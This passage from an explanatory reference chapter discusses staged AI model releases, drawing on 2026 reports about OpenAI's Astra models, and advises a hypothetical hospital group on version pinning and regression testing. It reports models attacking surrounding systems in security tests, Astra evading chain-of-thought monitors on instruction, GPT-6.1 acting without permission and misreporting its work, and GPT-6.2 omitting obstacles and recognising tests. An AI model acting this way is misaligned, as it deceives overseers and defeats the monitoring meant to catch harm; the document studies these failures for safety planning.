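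The developer doesn't always choose the partners alone. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group at the American government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). A group chosen this way may suit a security review, but it doesn't represent any wider population.

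### Restricted functions

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra mainly by function. In August the company said it could not rule out Astra having reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, its written rules for dangerous capabilities. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had confirmed that Astra had reached that level. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

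OpenAI staff had used Astra for weeks before its launch, according to the company's launch material. A model had to pass tests of its behaviour before this internal use could begin, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, and all paying users were to get it "over the coming days", according to launch text quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). A partner stage of a few days can find little except technical faults. The main restriction was on advanced cybersecurity work, which OpenAI opened only to a small group of testers, with defenders in an existing programme to follow.

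The restriction depends on how well the safeguards recognise such work. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs check for requests that the model doesn't refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will also prevent some legitimate work to repair weaknesses. OpenAI warns that the safeguards may even stop tasks with no obvious connection to security, especially long ones.

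Two sets of tests gave conflicting results about Astra's own conduct. OpenAI gave models very hard security tasks and tested whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. The tests differed, so both results may be right. But someone who had seen only one of them would have been confident about which model was safer, which is a reason to keep monitoring models after release.

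Astra is also harder to monitor. Developers monitor such models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI reports that Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol does, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI has seen such evasion mainly when the model was instructed to do it, and in normal tests Astra kept to its limits better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if Astra has also become better at evading the monitors, the lower count may not mean that it misbehaved less.

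### A release that stopped

OpenAI planned to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved the release at the end of September. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and did not accurately report what it had done. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it was more deceptive than its predecessor. It had also improved in one respect, as it was less "lazy" when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, described the choice as a trade-off. A model that gives up less easily may also be less inclined to stop and ask.

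OpenAI's process passed this reference's test for a trial, because a result changed a decision that already had a date. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, on 17 November, but it is less clear what standard that version had to meet. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the published record of its safety tests, rates the model level with GPT-6 Astra on most tests of behaviour but reports that it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. The passage appears in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blogger's commentary on the card. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved 6.1. The fault in 6.2 may be much milder, but a company could show this if it had written down a numerical limit in advance.

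The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi concludes that future tests will mislead more, so similar scores on the same tests may mean the company is losing ground. This conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, but the signs of test recognition do make the stages after testing more important.

### The dispute over learning through deployment

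OpenAI concludes from its July experience that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should release models gradually, watch them and be able to pause. Supporters of this policy add that people adapt to a technology by using it. They argue that schools can change their homework, and banks can change how they verify a caller's voice, more easily after several moderate changes in the technology than after one big one.

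A company's staff and partners who agree to try an early version of a model can't consent for the people who receive letters written with it or whose websites it visits as an agent. Releasing the model to everyone at once would also expose these people, and in greater numbers. This is a good argument for stages, but it doesn't justify releasing a model that isn't ready. The people affected also need a way to learn that a model was involved and to complain, because otherwise the developer will hear only from its customers.

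**Vetted early users are unlikely to include people who want to misuse the model.** If one account in 10,000 belongs to such a person (an invented figure), a group of 50 vetted partners will almost certainly include none. A developer could instead give the model to a random sample of the public, and 100,000 accounts would include about ten. That would be a useful test if the model might help those people write spam, but it would be reckless if the model might help them attack a power station. For the more dangerous kind of model, developers have to pay skilled testers to play the attacker, and these testers may not think of everything that real attackers do.

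**Companies want to expand.** OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI has a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports this allegation along with a claim that there were 80 incidents of lost control. OpenAI has, however, shelved one model and paused the training of others. It acknowledges that the pause hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, and wants common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Anthropic has delayed the first phase of training its new frontier models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any security incidents (reported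 in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)).

So commercial pressure doesn't always win, but the people who feel it still make the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can approve or reject its recommendations. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Unlike the bed manager in the invented hospital group,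 none of the four assessors can stop a release.

**Some harms are too severe to learn from by letting them happen.** A rule that stops the trial at the fifth harm makes sense for misaddressed letters, but not for an attack on a hospital's computers or a new disease, where even one is too many. For such severe risks, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to reduce the risk sufficiently before it deploys a model at the "High" level, and even during development for a model at the "Critical" level. A developer can also learn from near misses by counting the dangerous actions that its safeguards blocked. This works only if the monitors detect most dangerous actions, and Astra's ability to evade monitors on request suggests that they may not.

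**Adaptation takes longer than the stages do.** Defenders of gradual release reply that every stage gives some warning, and that a public announcement helps even those without access. GPT-2's staged release gave people nine months to prepare, but Argon's restricted stage gave them 13 days. In that time, a well-run software company might repair its worst weaknesses, but a small hospital would probably not have begun to respond. Developers who use this argument should set the length of the stage by how long slower organisations need.

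Deployment is a good way to learn about harms that are frequent, visible and reversible, but a steadily worse one as harms become rarer and more severe. A single model can cause both kinds of harm, so restricting particular functions is often more sensible than withholding or releasing the whole model.

### What a business can do

A business that builds on a general-purpose model can add its own release stages, though it can't control the developer's. Suppose the invented hospital group uses such a model to draft its 2,000 discharge letters a day.

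The group should first pin the version. Developers usually offer a fixed name for each version and a general name that always leads to the newest one. If the group's program uses the general name, all 40 hospitals will move to a new version on the day the developer chooses. Even a pinned version can behave differently if the developer changes the safeguards or servers around it. The faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected users who had changed nothing. The group can therefore run the same 50 test letters every night and look for a sudden difference.

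For a new version, the group needs a larger regression test, a fixed set of cases that it runs on both the old and new versions. The group might use 500 stored cases to check that each letter lists every medicine and allergy and keeps the headings that the family doctor's software searches for.

| Result for 500 letters (invented example) | Old version passes | Old version fails |
|---|---|---|
| New version passes | 467 | 18 |
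| New version fails | 13 | 2 |

The new version passes 485 letters and the old one 480. A difference of five means little, because the versions disagree on 31 letters and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 5.6 (√31). The 13 negative flips deserve more attention. Like an agent's notes, the letters can differ between runs, so the group should run the old version twice. If eight letters that passed the first time fail the second, roughly eight of the 13 flips may be unrelated to the update. Staff can rerun all 13 several times and read those that keep failing.

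Some tests should come from the developer's own list of weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely to omit known obstacles, so the group can remove the blood results from 20 cases and count how often the model mentions in its letter that they are missing, because a letter without that warning will still read well.

The group also has to test what happens when the model stops. OpenAI warns that if its monitor pauses Astra, ChatGPT users can review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API ends. If this happened to 2% of the letters, 40 patients a day would go home without one, unless the group's program passed those cases to a person. Engineers can test whether it does by simulating a stop.

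After that, the group can stage its own switch, beginning with a shadow run and then a single hospital, where doctors compare each draft with the patient's record. The group has to start early. Suppose the developer will withdraw the old version 90 days after the new one appears. Two weeks of tests and shadow running, 30 days at one hospital and 30 days at ten take 74 days. The remaining 16 are too few to repeat the 30-day stage at ten hospitals if it fails. So the group should ask for a longer overlap in its contract, or use fewer stages for work where a person checks every output.

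An introductory price can also rush a business into switching models. Google set a price for Argon that would double after 30 November, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. To get the lower price, a customer had to switch within seven weeks of the wider release, when people outside Google knew least about how the model behaves. The group should base its budget on the later price and ignore the discount when it sets the date.

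Finally, the group needs a fallback in case the developer withdraws a version immediately or closes the group's account. It could use a second developer's model if it regularly runs the regression test on that model. But when a large service fails, many of its other customers will turn to the same alternative, which may then slow down or fail too. A printed template that doctors fill in by hand takes longer but doesn't depend on any model.
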